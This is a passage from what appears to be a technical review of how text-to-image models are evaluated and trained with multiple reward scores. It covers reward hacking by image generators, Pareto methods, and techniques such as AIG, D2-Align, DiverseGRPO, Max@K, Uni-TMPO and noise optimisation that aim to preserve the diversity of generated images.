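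The number of scores in a benchmark also overstates how much separate information it provides. In the Chinese-language results of Li and colleagues, the models' rankings for aesthetics and for match to the prompt have a correlation of 0.95, so either ranking nearly determines the other. In the OneIG-Bench results, the correlation between the rankings for match to the prompt and for diversity is about −0.6. One diversity score therefore adds more information to a benchmark than another score for how good each image is.

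### Scoring several attempts at a prompt

Most benchmarks that check whether an image matches its prompt generate only one image per prompt. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, generated 256 and asked how often at least one of the first $k$ would pass. If each image for a prompt passes with probability $q$, the chance is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k$$

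which they average over prompts. Suppose one model always succeeds on half the prompts and never on the rest, while another succeeds 40 percent of the time on every prompt. The first model leads by 50 percent to 40 with one image. With four images it still has 50 percent, and the second has 87.

They applied this to distilled models, fast students trained to imitate slower teachers. For measures without a pass mark, they used the best score among $k$ images. On four benchmarks, all five students beat their teachers when each model made one image per prompt, but the teachers overtook them in 16 of the 20 comparisons as the number of images grew. Strong guidance had a similar effect. These less diverse models would have looked like improvements on an ordinary benchmark.

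The method can't detect repetition among images that all pass. On three prompts that one teacher and its student both got right every time, the teacher's images were 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart in CLIP features as the student's. Pass@k is the same for both models on those prompts, so the difference shows up only in a direct measure of diversity.

### Training on one score while watching others

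In January 2026, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, reported what happens to other scores when training raises one. They used Janus-Pro, which builds an image from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text, instead of removing noise. They trained separate copies with four rewards:

- HPS, the preference predictor HPSv2
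- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects appear
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt
- HPS and the object detector together

Training lasted about 3,000 steps, although the researchers plotted only the first 1,200 for HPS because its measurements began to collapse soon afterwards.

Each reward mainly improved the scores most like itself. Training on HPS raised HPS and the LAION aesthetic score but clearly lowered the detector and prompt-match scores. Training on either the detector or ORM raised that reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and a measure of technical image quality. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which were not used in training, did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards.

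The images changed in ways that fit these results. HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours, and the detector and ORM produced plain scenes with the requested object in the middle. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the colours remained oversaturated. All four rewards also produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. The researchers say the detector and ORM reduced diversity too, but they judged this by looking at the images rather than measuring it.

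### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues suspected that the rewards were failing to penalise malformed objects. To check, they collected 202 pairs, each with one clean and one malformed image for the same prompt, and counted how often each score was higher for the clean image. HPS had an accuracy of 0.53, which is indistinguishable from guessing with so few pairs, and the aesthetic score had an accuracy of 0.42. The detector and ORM gave tied scores to most pairs because they still count a malformed object, such as a bent racket, as present. ImageReward was the most accurate of the existing scores, at 0.68.

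Their own score, ArtifactReward, had an accuracy of 0.80. To compute it, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, then divided the probability of "no" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They started with a simple question and used a program to rewrite it repeatedly based on the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled images, without retraining the model. The final wording includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. ArtifactReward had an advantage in the comparison because it was the only score tuned to find unrealistic artifacts.

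Hong and colleagues then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each reward. The table gives results for the larger of two Janus-Pro models, which has 7 billion parameters, on WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge. Each cell shows the result without ArtifactReward, then the result with it.

| Training reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
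| HPS | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Object detector | 0.44 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |

Training on HPS alone made the images prettier but less realistic, which is good evidence of reward hacking. Adding the detector restored most of the lost realism. The combination beat both of its parts on all three measures, so the paper's description of combined rewards as "only partial mitigation" seems a little harsh for this benchmark. ArtifactReward then made the images even more realistic but usually somewhat less attractive, probably because it made the colours less vivid.

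However, in the smaller version with 1 billion parameters, every reward improved all three WISE measures. Training with HPS alone raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45. A fall in some automatic scores during training therefore doesn't show that the images got worse overall. A weak model may have so much room to improve that even a flawed reward helps it.

None of these results shows whether ArtifactReward preserves variety, since it too scores one image at a time.

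### Weighted sums

The usual way to train on several scores is to add them up. With weights $w_k$, the reward for an image $x$ is

$$R(x) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x)$$

Developers of released models also train with more than one score. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) reports using Flow-GRPO with an aesthetic score and a score for how well the image matches the prompt, much as Chen and colleagues added CLIP to HPS when training FLUX.

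Combining several scores in $R$ still gives one number per image, so with a weak KL penalty the model still comes to produce mostly the images with the highest total. Adding scores can make that total a better measure of which images are good, and can change which mode the model collapses to. It can also slow the collapse if the modes do well on different scores, since a marble kitchen that leads on one score and trails on another has a smaller lead overall. But it doesn't reward the model for producing a second kind of kitchen.

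Rewards added with equal weights rarely have equal influence, because their scores vary by different amounts. Suppose two images have raw scores of 0.30 and 0.29 from HPSv2, and 0.4 and 1.0 from an object detector. The sums are 0.70 and 1.29, so almost all of the difference between them comes from the detector. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) proposes computing a separate advantage for each reward, so that differences in scale no longer matter. But this can also magnify trivial gaps. If these two images were the whole group, HPSv2's gap of 0.01 would count as much as the detector's gap of 0.6.

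### Pareto fronts

A weighted sum also sets in advance how much of one quality is worth giving up for another. Pareto methods postpone that decision. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates.

Suppose three models have these scores for preference and diversity, and someone ranks them by $w \times \text{preference} + (1-w) \times \text{diversity}$:

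| Model | Preference | Diversity | Sum at w = 0.7 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All three are on the Pareto front, because moving from any one to another lowers at least one of the two scores. But B doesn't win at any weight. A beats B when $w$ is above 3/7 (about 0.43), C beats B when $w$ is below 4/7 (about 0.57), and every weight meets at least one of these conditions. On a graph, B lies below the line from A to C, and a weighted sum can never select a point there. If B scored 0.6 on both measures, it would lie above the line and win for weights between 0.43 and 0.57.

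Whether rejecting B is a mistake depends on what users need. Someone who could use A for half of all jobs and C for the other half would average 0.55 on both measures, which beats B. But that average doesn't help a user who needs every set of images to be both attractive and varied. A better rule for that user is a minimum on each measure, such as 0.4, which only B meets.

The Pareto front eliminates some models but doesn't rank the rest, and it eliminates fewer as the number of measures grows. If 20 models had unrelated scores on two measures, three or four of them would be on the front on average. With five measures, about 14 would be.

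### Pareto methods in training

Ba, Zhang and colleagues compared weighted sums with a Pareto method in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026). They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four scores: CLIP, HPS, their earlier ICT score and HP, another preference predictor. The scores conflict. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, CLIP had risen by 7.3 percent and ICT by 6.2 percent, but HPS had fallen by 2.8 percent and HP by 4.4 percent.

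The method first generates 50 images for each prompt and keeps the score combinations that no other image dominates as targets. Training then uses optimal transport to match the scores of newly generated images to these targets with the smallest total distance, and adjusts the generator to reduce that distance. GPT-4o periodically checks the images for signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, training drops the score responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Training then continues with the remaining scores, ICT and HP, using targets taken from the new images.

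The researchers compared each trained model's images with the starting model's and counted how many were better on all four scores and how many were worse on all four. Ten people also chose between images from the Pareto-trained model and images from each alternative, using 300 prompts.

| Training | Better on all four scores | Worse on all four scores | People chose the Pareto model's image over this one |
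|---|---|---|---|
| HPS alone | 8.0% | 3.1% | 74% |
| HP alone | 13.7% | 4.1% | 61% |
| Weighted sum of all four | 13.4% | 2.6% | 80% |
| Equal average of four separately trained models | 11.2% | 3.7% | 74% |
| Pareto method | 17.1% | 2.4% | – |

The weighted sum in the table was the best of four tested, judged by the share of images that improved on all four scores. It still did no better on that measure than HP alone, and human judges preferred the Pareto model to it by a wider margin than they preferred the Pareto model to HP alone. Adding weaker scores to a good one can evidently do harm. Even with the Pareto model, which did best, only about one image in six improved on every score.

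Two of the paper's explanations are less convincing than its results. It classifies ICT and HP as "strong" scores partly because they do well on Pick-High, a dataset from the same earlier project as ICT. It also attributes reward hacking to methods that aim for the same maximum score on every prompt, with the loss $C - \sum_k w_k r_k(x)$, but the constant $C$ doesn't affect the gradient, so it can't push training in the wrong direction. The targets for each prompt may help simply because they give training a point at which to stop.

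The main comparisons do not include diversity. Using several targets per prompt might preserve some variety, but each target is only a list of four scores, so identical images could all match it.

*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose the weights after training. During training, the program picks random weights for each group of images, gives these weights to the model as an extra input, and uses them to combine the losses. The user can then move a slider between, say, photorealism and a pencil sketch without retraining. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two other generators, for image editing and video, a single model trained this way matched or beat models trained separately for fixed weights.

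This could protect requested variety, since a user who wants sketches no longer has to accept the developer's preference for photographs. It doesn't guarantee that different seeds will produce different images once the slider is set. The main version also combines the losses with a weighted sum, so it targets only trade-offs that some weighted sum would select, and would miss one like model B.

### Choosing a model with several scores

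One objection to multi-score evaluation is that many of the scores overlap, as HPSv2 and PickScore did in the experiment by Kim and Mills. If a benchmark averages five predictors that all score attractive faces higher, the bias remains but looks better supported. Similarly, combining HPS with a detector could not correct the malformed rackets, because neither penalised them.

Weights also conceal value judgements. WISE combines its three measures into a total with weights of 0.7 for match to the prompt, 0.2 for realism and 0.1 for aesthetics. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS and the detector raised the larger Janus-Pro's total from 0.516 to 0.522. If the weights for realism and aesthetics were swapped, the total would fall from 0.527 to 0.517. Whether ArtifactReward helped therefore depends on whether realism matters more than aesthetics, and an illustrator and a news editor could reasonably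 disagree about that.

One argument for a combined score is that someone choosing a model has to pick one, and neither a list of 56 grades nor a front with 14 models on it identifies which. Several imperfect scores are still useful together if they differ enough, because a gain on only one of them is suspicious. Hong and colleagues could see that HPS training was going wrong because the detector's score fell, and Ba and colleagues used the same idea when they counted the images that improved on all four scores.

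This is a good argument for reporting several scores that measure different things and for ranking models by stated priorities. It doesn't justify leaving diversity out of the ranking, or averaging it with so many other scores that a complete collapse in diversity would barely change the result. A buyer who needs variety could first reject every model below a minimum diversity score, measured at similar levels of prompt-following, and then rank the rest by preference.

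## Trials of training methods meant to preserve diversity

Adding more scores to the reward still doesn't encourage a generator to produce varied images for the same prompt, so researchers have tried other changes. Some keep the generator close to its starting model. Others correct the preference score, reward sets of images instead of single ones, or leave the trained generator unchanged and choose its starting noise more carefully. Most report more variety with little or no loss in quality, but the comparisons are often less fair than they appear.

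### Staying near the starting model

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but its weight is hard to choose. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL with DRaFT-1, using PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward. They tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 50. SDXL produced good images at a weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each weight needs its own training run of 32 GPU-hours, so trying all eight with one model and one score takes 256 GPU-hours.

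The penalty also removes much of the improvement. When Tan and colleagues added one to their Flow-GRPO training of FLUX.1 Dev, the gain in PickScore shrank from 1.7 points to 0.7 on the hundredfold scale, and the fall in the Vendi score shrank from 2.3 to 1.5. The penalty therefore removed about 60 percent of the gain and prevented about 35 percent of the loss. They tested only one penalty weight, so a better-tuned penalty might have worked better.

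Jena and colleagues argue that the usual penalty is wasteful because it restrains every denoising step, when variety depends mostly on the early ones. Their alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), applies no penalty during training. It mixes the two models when the user generates an image. At each step, the sampler combines their predictions as

$$\gamma(t)\, f_{\text{start}}(x_t, t) + (1-\gamma(t))\, f_{\text{trained}}(x_t, t)$$

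where $\gamma$ is 1 at the first step and falls to 0 by the last. The starting model chooses the composition and the trained model finishes the picture. A user can change how quickly $\gamma$ falls without retraining anything, although the sampler has to run both models at every step where both have some weight.

One trial compared AIG with the KL penalty and with a simpler method, LoRA scaling. DRaFT trains a small set of weights that are added to the original ones, and LoRA scaling multiplies these added weights by a fraction, such as one half. Variety was measured by generating 50 images for each of 40 prompts and checking how closely their spread matched the starting model's. AIG gave the best trade-off between reward and variety on models trained on PickScore, but its lead was smaller on those trained on HPSv2.

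In a user study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred AIG's images to plain DRaFT's for both diversity and quality. Plain DRaFT had no protection against collapse, so the votes don't show whether people would notice any advantage AIG has over a KL penalty.

AIG works only if the starting model's composition is acceptable. If the early steps lay out two deer when the prompt specifies three, the trained model takes over too late to add another. Jena and colleagues acknowledge that AIG did little to improve how well images match their prompts. It is better suited to changing style.

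### Correcting the score

Clark and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by randomly switching off parts of the predictor during training, so that the generator could not exploit any one part. The images collapsed anyway, even when more than 95 percent of the predictor was off. Jena and colleagues explain that this happens because the predictor, averaged over all the random choices, still gives each image one score, and training moves toward whatever has the highest average.

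Chen and colleagues deliberately change the score instead. Their method, D2-Align, began with an observation about HPS-v2.1, which compares a list of numbers for the image with a list for the prompt. It gave a high score to an oily, overworked picture when the prompt asked for minimalism, and adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered that score. They train a program to find a direction in which to shift the prompt's numbers, rather than searching for words to add to the prompt.

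In the first stage, the generator stays frozen while the program adjusts the direction over 3,000 steps to raise the corrected scores of the generator's images. To compute a corrected score, the program adds the direction to the prompt's embedding to get one point, subtracts it to get another, and rescales both to length 1. It then finds a third point by going from the second toward the first for 1.5 times the distance between them. The corrected score is the similarity between the image and this third point. In the second stage, the direction stays fixed and the generator trains for 20 steps to raise the corrected score.

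Chen and colleagues describe this as removing the predictor's biases, but the first stage includes no information about which features are biases. It searches for whatever direction raises the scores of images that the starting generator already makes. That direction probably points toward what those images have in common, so D2-Align may partly be another way of keeping the trained model near the starting one.

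The table gives its results on FLUX.1 Dev. The last row comes from a separate test in which Chen and colleagues put the corrected score into DanceGRPO and changed nothing else.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | GenEval | Face similarity (IDS) | Style coverage (ASC) | Layout variety (SDI) | Photographic variance (PVS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev, before training | 0.310 | 0.240 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
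| D2-Align, HPS | 0.343 | 0.246 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| D2-Align, HPS and CLIP | 0.314 | 0.246 | 0.660 | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO, corrected HPS | 0.319 | 0.242 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

D2-Align improved all four diversity scores while raising HPS-v2.1 by 0.033. Flow-GRPO raised HPS-v2.1 by more (0.057), so comparing their diversity directly favours D2-Align. A fairer comparison is with the Flow-GRPO baseline trained on both HPS-v2.1 and CLIP, which had the same HPS-v2.1 score (0.343) and GenEval score (0.636) as D2-Align trained on HPS alone. This baseline scored 0.133 for style coverage, against 0.253 for D2-Align, and 0.506 for layout variety, against 0.636.

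The difference is large for equal scores, but the correction may not be its only cause. D2-Align trained for only 20 steps and scored reconstructed images. SRPO did the same, and it raised style coverage without any correction.

In the DanceGRPO test, which holds the algorithm fixed, the correction raised style coverage from 0.130 to 0.205 and photographic variance from 0.259 to 0.437. It also reduced the gain in HPS-v2.1 from 5.1 points to 0.9, and PickScore barely changed. A model that had learned little from its reward would also keep its variety, so this test doesn't establish that the correction lets a model improve and stay varied.

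People's choices are better evidence. Twenty evaluators compared images from the original FLUX, D2-Align and three other trained models on 100 prompts. They chose D2-Align's image as the best overall 48 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. In a separate comparison of variety, they chose D2-Align 37 percent of the time for style and 34 percent for lighting and colour, more often than the original FLUX on both.

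### Paying more for rare images

Neither AIG nor D2-Align measures how much the images in a set differ. DiverseGRPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, does. The model generates a group of images for one prompt, and DreamSim measures the distance between every pair. A clustering program then sorts the group into clusters of similar images. If the group has $N$ images and a cluster has $n$, each image in that cluster earns the bonus

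$$E = \sqrt{\frac{N}{n}}$$

The program adds 0.7 times this bonus to the image's preference score, and GRPO uses the total as the reward.

Suppose eight images fall into clusters of six and two. Each image in the larger cluster gets a bonus of $\sqrt{8/6} \approx 1.15$, and each image in the smaller one gets $\sqrt{8/2} = 2$. If all eight have the same preference score, GRPO's normalisation gives the two rarer images an advantage of 1.73 and the other six an advantage of −0.58, so the update makes the rarer kind more common. When the two clusters are the same size, the bonuses are equal and favour neither kind.

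The weight on the bonus matters only when the preference scores differ. If they are equal, these advantages would be the same for any positive weight, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues report average PickScores of around 0.88, with a difference of 0.003 between their method and Flow-GRPO. In the example, the weighted bonuses differ by 0.59. If training uses the same scale, the bonus would outweigh almost any difference in preference.

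The method also replaces the KL penalty with a constraint on the first four denoising steps (out of 10 in training for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and six for FLUX.1 Dev) and leaves the later steps unconstrained. The constraint penalises the squared distance between the trained and starting models' predictions. The KL penalty is weak in the early steps because it divides by the amount of noise, which the constraint doesn't do. In an ablation, the constraint alone preserved some diversity, and adding the bonus preserved considerably more.

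| Starting model and reward | DreamSim distance, Flow-GRPO | DreamSim distance, DiverseGRPO | ImageReward, Flow-GRPO | ImageReward, DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 1.365 | 1.401 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 1.350 | 1.396 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 1.304 | 1.324 |

The gains in DreamSim distance are between 14 and 19 percent, though the paper's summary gives 13 to 18. DiverseGRPO also scored slightly higher than Flow-GRPO on four automatic quality metrics (CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward) in all three comparisons. However, the results for the run trained on HPSv3 don't include HPSv3 scores, so it is unclear whether DiverseGRPO raised that score as much as Flow-GRPO did.

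The diversity results are harder to trust because DreamSim, which measures diversity, also forms the clusters that earn the bonus. Liu and colleagues report that DiverseGRPO also improved three other measures, but all three measure how close the images stay to the starting model's, which is what the early-step constraint enforces. The Flow-GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, so the comparison shows that DiverseGRPO beats training without one, but not whether it beats training with a well-tuned one.

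### Counting the best image for each mode

A clustering program decides for itself which differences matter. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, name the modes in advance. A scorer rates each image on every mode, such as how red or how blue it is. The reward for a set of $k$ images takes the best rating on each mode and adds these up:

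$$G = \sum_{d} \max_{i}\, r_d(x_i)$$

Four purely red images earn 1 for red and nothing for the other colours. A set with one red, one blue, one green and one grey image earns 4. If each image belongs to exactly one mode, and mode $d$ has probability $q_d$, the expected reward is

$$\sum_d \big[\,1-(1-q_d)^k\,\big]$$

The expected reward for a set of four images is 1.34 when two modes have shares of 90 and 10 percent, and 1.88 when the shares are equal. With $k=1$, it is always 1, regardless of the shares. During training, an image receives credit on a mode to the extent that it outscores the other images there, so another copy of a well-covered mode receives very little.

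Onoda and colleagues first trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using a separate rating for each of seven colours. They computed each rating from the pixels and multiplied it by PickScore to discourage bad images. They then generated 12 images per prompt, took the best rating for each colour, and averaged those ratings. The original model scored 0.236, the model trained by ordinary GRPO with the same ratings scored 0.227, and the model trained by the new method scored 0.370.

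A second experiment used five categories of perceived race as modes. Training used descriptions of people that mentioned no occupation, and testing used 16 generated images for each of 200 occupations. Diversity was scored from 0, when only one category appears, to 1, when all five are equally common across all the images. With images classified by FairFace, which was not used in training, the score rose from 0.494 to 0.771 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.387 to 0.581 on FLUX.1 Dev. PickScore stayed about the same or rose slightly.

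Those scores pool images from all the occupations, so they overstate the variety a single user would see. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, all five categories appeared in only 19 percent of the 16-image sets, up from 9 percent. If a generator picked each category with equal probability for every prompt, the figure would be 86 percent. Different occupations probably still lean toward different categories.

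The method suits cases where someone can list the modes and score them reliably, which would be difficult for the prompt "a kitchen". It also can't add a mode that the generator never produces, because it can only reward images that have been generated.

### Matching target shares

A distribution-wise reward scores a group of images by how closely it matches a reference distribution, so someone has to choose the reference first. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*, avoid this by deriving the target from the preference scores themselves. Their method, Uni-TMPO, standardises the scores in a group and assigns image $i$ the target share

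$$q_i = \frac{e^{\beta \tilde r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \tilde r_j}}$$

where $\tilde r_i$ is the standardised score. Here a larger $\beta$ favours high scores more strongly, the reverse of its role in the KL penalty. The program also works out the relative probability that the model gives to each image's whole denoising path. It raises that probability if it is below the target and lowers it if it is above. GRPO, by contrast, keeps favouring any image that scores above the average.

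For four images scoring 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, with $\beta = 1$, Uni-TMPO's target shares are 4, 10, 25 and 61 percent. The shares would be the same if the gaps were a hundred times larger, so Uni-TMPO, like GRPO, magnifies trivial differences. It protects diversity by keeping the top image's target below 100 percent, which leaves a share for the other images.

Training FLUX.1 Dev on PickScore raised its PickScore from 22.60 to 24.30 with Uni-TMPO and to 24.23 with Flow-GRPO. The two methods also had almost the same HPS score (0.380 and 0.381). The average distance between images, measured with the general image network DINOv2, was 0.258 for Uni-TMPO, 0.212 for Flow-GRPO and 0.214 for the original model. Because DINOv2 was not part of the training, this is a cleaner result than DiverseGRPO's. However, the main results give one figure per method, with no spread between runs, and don't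 include human judgements of the images.

### Constraining perceptual variety

Tan and colleagues, who showed that an ordinary entropy bonus can't preserve a flow model's diversity, propose replacing it with one based on how the images look. At each step, their program decodes the picture with and without the sampler's random noise, passes both versions through an image encoder, and measures the distance between the results. Their method, Perc-EC, adds this distance, scaled by the amount of noise, to the image's reward, so an image gets a higher reward when the noise visibly changed it.

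A variant called Perc-VC subtracts the corresponding distance in the model's compressed space. This distance depends only on the size of the random draws, so subtracting it keeps an image from getting a higher reward just because its noise was strong. Both methods add the extra term to the reward before GRPO normalises it. When Tan and colleagues instead made the term a separate training objective, it conflicted with the preference reward and training became unstable.

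The table shows results for Perc-VC on FLUX.1 Dev trained on PickScore. The weights apply to the extra term. The last two columns give Vendi scores for 100 images per prompt, computed with features from DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and CLIP, respectively.

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPS-v2.1 | Vendi (DINO) | Vendi (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 1.089 | 0.312 | 5.14 | 2.61 |
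| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 1.375 | 0.337 | 2.82 | 1.69 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 1.289 | 0.323 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| Perc-VC, PickScore encoder, weight 0.03 | 0.246 | 1.489 | 0.348 | 3.61 | 2.17 |
| Perc-VC, PickScore encoder, weight 0.10 | 0.240 | 1.335 | 0.335 | 5.44 | 7.33 |
| Perc-VC, DINO encoder, weight 0.10 | 0.237 | 1.328 | 0.332 | 6.88 | 3.94 |

This trial is one of the few that include a KL penalty among the baselines. At a weight of 0.03, Perc-VC kept about as much variety as the penalty did, measured by DINO features, but its PickScore was 1.3 points higher on the hundredfold scale, a gap that corresponds to a predicted 79 percent preference for its images. Perc-VC also beat plain Flow-GRPO on every score in the table, so at least some of Flow-GRPO's loss of variety did not improve quality.

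At a weight of 0.10, the images became more varied than the original model's by both measures, and the preference scores fell back somewhat. Developers can therefore choose how much quality to trade for variety, though they need to retrain the model for each weight they try.

### Optimising the noise after training

*It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the starting noise and leaves the score and the model unchanged. The method draws four starting noises for a prompt, generates four images, and computes how much the images differ and how good each one is. It then adjusts the noises repeatedly, as ReNO does, but to improve both measures. A further term keeps each noise at a plausible overall strength. The process ends when the images are varied enough or the computing budget runs out.

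The tests used SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell, two distilled models that need only a few denoising steps. For comparison, an earlier search method started with 64 noise samples and selected four that gave different images.

| Model and method | DreamSim distance | Vendi score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, random noise | 0.262 | 2.00 | 0.284 |
| SDXL-Turbo, search | 0.336 | 2.77 | 0.273 |
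| SDXL-Turbo, optimised noise | 0.457 | 4.00 | 0.292 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, random noise | 0.307 | 2.01 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, search | 0.413 | 2.47 | 0.296 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, optimised noise | 0.446 | 2.75 | 0.293 |

On SDXL-Turbo, both variety and HPSv2 rose. On FLUX.1 schnell, variety rose but HPSv2 (multiplied by 100) fell by 1.1 points, even though the program was designed to keep it high. A drop of that size predicts that about 25 percent of people would choose the optimised image over an ordinary one.

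The researchers also tried pink noise, in which broad patterns are stronger than in ordinary noise. Without any optimisation, it raised the DreamSim distance on FLUX.1 schnell from 0.307 to 0.362 and lowered HPSv2 by 0.7 points. Using pink noise takes almost no extra computing, and the result fits the evidence that the coarse features settled early in denoising account for much of a model's variety.

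Harrington and colleagues showed that a distilled model can produce far more variety than it does with random seeds, but they did not compare a model before and after preference training. A model that has lost modes through reward training might also be capable of more variety than random seeds produce, or plausible noise might reach only the modes it has left.

### Exploiting a diversity bonus

A diversity bonus is itself a reward, so a generator can exploit it. Onoda and colleagues found signs of this when they varied the set size $k$. Category balance improved on all three of their evaluators up to $k=5$. Beyond that, it kept improving on CLIP, the evaluator used in training, but levelled off on the other two. They chose $k=5$, the number of categories, instead of the size with the highest reward.

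Tan and colleagues' results show a similar dependence on the training features. With a weight of 0.10 and PickScore's encoder, which is built on CLIP, Perc-VC nearly tripled the Vendi score in CLIP features but raised the score in DINO features by only 6 percent. Switching to the DINO encoder raised the DINO score and almost halved the CLIP score. Some of the added variety must therefore be specific to the network that supplied the bonus, and a viewer might see less of it than the higher score suggests.

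The Vendi score of 4.00 on SDXL-Turbo calls for the same caution. Harrington and colleagues computed it with the same kind of features that they optimised. It is also the maximum for four images, which, taken literally, means that four images made from one prompt had nothing in common. The rise in DreamSim distance is more convincing because DreamSim was not an objective in that experiment. Their user study is also more convincing, since people's judgements of diversity agreed with the automatic measures.

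With DiverseGRPO, if one image in a group of eight ignores the prompt, it may form its own cluster and earn a bonus of 2.83, the largest available. Only the preference score counts against it. The last stage of the clustering, k-means, divides images into a chosen number of clusters even when they are nearly identical, so a slight change in colour could earn a bonus meant for a new composition. However, Liu and colleagues' examples show real differences, such as an elephant seen from the side, and the higher CLIP scores suggest that ignoring the prompt was not a widespread problem.

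### Baselines and costs

The developers of each method also ran the baselines, and results for the same baseline can differ widely. Tan and colleagues and the Uni-TMPO team both used Flow-GRPO to train FLUX.1 Dev on PickScore, and their runs raised PickScore by nearly the same amount, from 22.6 to 24.3 and 24.2 respectively. The average distance between images in DINO features fell by 23 percent in Tan and colleagues' run, while the DINOv2 distance fell by 1 percent in the Uni-TMPO run. The prompts and exact measures differed, but the gap is too wide to treat either figure as the normal effect of Flow-GRPO. A percentage improvement over such a baseline depends heavily on how much diversity the baseline lost.

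The main comparisons also don't test these remedies against one another. Even if each one beats training without a remedy, a developer still wouldn't know which to use. Several could be combined, since a developer could correct a score and also reward sets of images or change the noise.

Most of the training methods require little extra computation. Perc-EC lengthened each training iteration by 1 to 3 percent. Uni-TMPO took 37 percent less time per iteration than Flow-GRPO, because images in a group share some of their denoising steps. Max@K requires more computation as the list of modes grows, because the group for each prompt must contain more images than there are modes for the set to be large enough to cover them all.

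Optimising the noise moves computation from the developer to the user, who must repeat it for every set of images. This is practical on models that need only a few steps, but can take too long on slower ones. Jena and colleagues estimated that DOODL, an older method that optimises the noise of a 50-step model to raise a score, would take 775 GPU-hours to generate images for a standard list of about 1,600 prompts, or nearly half an hour per prompt. They estimated that AIG would finish the whole list in less than 30 minutes.

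## Comparisons of released models and studies of their users

Released models differ in many ways at once, including their size, training data and default settings. Comparing them therefore provides little evidence about any single cause, unlike a controlled training experiment, which changes one thing about a generator. The comparisons do show what users get, and whether newer models produce less varied images than older ones.

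### From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL-Turbo

Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, compared four open text-to-image models: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, the later SDXL, and SDXL-Turbo, a fast version distilled from SDXL. They ran the models at several guidance settings, except SDXL-Turbo, which has none. They also tried keeping only the images with the highest CLIP scores. They plotted each combination of model and settings as a point and drew the Pareto fronts from these points.

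To measure consistency, they used a language model to turn each caption into questions about what the image should show, and a second model to answer them from the image. For diversity, they generated ten images for each of 5,000 photo captions and used DreamSim to measure how similar the ten were. For realism, they measured how closely each image resembled a real photograph with the same caption. They also computed precision, which measures realism, and recall, which measures diversity, on 30,000 images, one per caption.

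Consistency and realism mostly rose together, while diversity fell. SDXL had the best consistency, with at least 95 percent of the questions answered correctly at its best settings. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced the most varied images for a single caption, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the highest recall. SDXL-Turbo's images were about as realistic as SDXL's by the DreamSim measure but much less varied.

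Stronger default guidance can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers varied the guidance and no setting they tried made SDXL as varied as Stable Diffusion 1.5 at its most varied. But raising guidance from 1.01 to 3 gave the largest gains in consistency and usually reduced diversity. Raising it past 7.5 usually brought no further gain in realism.

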